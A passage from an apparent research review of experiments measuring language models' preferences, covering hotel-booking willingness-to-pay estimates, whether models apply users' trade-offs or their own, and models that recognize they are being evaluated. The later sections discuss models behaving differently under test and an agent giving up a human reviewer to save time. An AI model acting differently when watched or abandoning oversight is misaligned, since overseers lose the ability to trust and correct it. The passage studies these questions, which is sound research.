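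Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, willingness to pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. It was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. These differences affected what the models bought. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict whether a model favoured price or quality.

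Kireyev calculated these figures from the logarithm of price, so the same number of dollars matters less for an expensive room. Willingness to pay then depends on the starting price:

willingness to pay = (β_review/|β_log price|) × price.

The published figures are marginal rates of substitution at a price of $250, and they can be far from the price change that compensates for a whole review point. If a $250 room gains one point, it remains equally attractive when its price is multiplied by e^(β_review/|β_log price|). For GPT-5.4 this means an extra $134, instead of the marginal $107. For Phi-4 Mini the price would have to rise to about $18,000, more than ten times the price of the most expensive room in the benchmark. To accept one point less, Phi-4 Mini would need a discount of $247 on the $250 room. Its marginal rate of $1,071 shows that it puts little weight on price, but isn't a reliable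 forecast of what it would pay for a better hotel. GPT-5.4's smaller figure also depends on the logarithmic price formula, although a linear one fits that model's choices better.

All 20 models valued a review point more than people seem to. Estimates for people, based on hotel prices and real bookings, range from $0 to about $61 a point, but they come from different situations and methods, and nobody has given the PriceBench choices to people.

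Willingness to pay fell in five models that Kireyev asked to reason in writing before answering, and Phi-4 Mini's dropped from $1,020 to $147 in this test. Adding a description of a client raised it in all six models tested, including from $70 to $215 for Gemma 2 9B. The models' ranking by willingness to pay was more stable than the dollar values, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each new format and the original. Values fitted to choices between two hotels also predicted a model's pick out of five hotels 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is better evidence for a real trade-off than a good fit to the original choices would be, even though the exact price of a review point depends on the prompt.

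### Whose trade-off is it?

A willingness to pay estimated this way may reflect the model's own goals or its guess about what the user wants. Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user relied on them for every decision and that they had to choose on the user's behalf. A model whose own goals give no weight to harbour views should still pay for one if it predicts that the user would like it. The large changes for business travellers and students fit the second explanation well, since a good assistant would book different rooms for them.

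The PriceBench prompt has the model choose a room to book for one night and doesn't mention a user. The model may still assume a typical guest, because it has no use for a hotel room itself. Describing a client changed the estimates, which suggests that assumptions about the guest matter, but this doesn't show what the model assumed when the prompt described nobody.

An experimenter could test whether a model is applying its users' trade-offs or its own by telling it what each user would pay. Suppose three users would pay $30, $60 and $120 for a review point. If the model's choices imply values of $30, $60 and $120, it is applying the users' trade-offs. If they imply $90, $105 and $135, the model is giving equal weight to the user's amount and its own default of $150. That default could be a goal, or it could come from a belief that users don't state their preferences accurately. Evidence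 that the stated amounts are correct, such as a long record of the user's bookings, should reduce the influence of a belief but not of a goal.

Choices about the model's own work are less open to this problem. Nothing in Wang and colleagues' tasks suggested that the user wanted fewer temperature conversions but more metaphors. A model might still infer that nobody needs 160 conversions. Researchers could test for this by stating in the prompt why the user needs the longer list.

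### Models that suspect a test

Many language models can recognize when they are being evaluated, and may then choose what they predict the evaluators want. The points game is easy to recognize as an evaluation, since few real users would threaten to delete a model over a single point. In pilot runs, Tagliabue and Dung found that Claude Opus 4 often suggested that the room of criticism was a test of its reasoning or ethics. It no longer did so in the main experiment, and they suspect this was because the tone of the letters had changed.

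Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' awareness of being tested could have influenced the results, but consider it a smaller threat to their study than to most. The models had to do the work they chose, and most of the choices had no obviously correct answer. A model trying to impress an evaluator would probably volunteer for the longer list of conversions, so awareness of a test should have made the aversion to tedium look weaker rather than produced it. This argument doesn't apply to shutdown and oversight, where a model that wanted to appear safe might accept outcomes it would otherwise avoid.

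In the bargaining study, Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they recognized the experiments, and their answers didn't predict their behavior. But recognizing the ultimatum game is different from believing that someone is testing you, and small models may be less likely than large ones to act on such a belief.

A direct test would run the same sweep in two settings, one that looks like a laboratory game and one that looks like ordinary work. For example, an agent managing a company's servers could choose between finishing a job sooner and keeping a human reviewer involved, with the time saved rising from one minute to several hours. The experimenter could assign runs to the two settings at random, check how often the model suspects a test in each, and compare the switch points. Sorting the runs by whether the model mentions a test wouldn't be enough, because a model can suspect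 a test without saying so, and the runs in which it mentions one may differ in other ways. If the model gives up the reviewer to save 20 minutes at work, but in the laboratory version doesn't do so until it would save three hours, the laboratory figure would badly underestimate how readily it gives up oversight at work.
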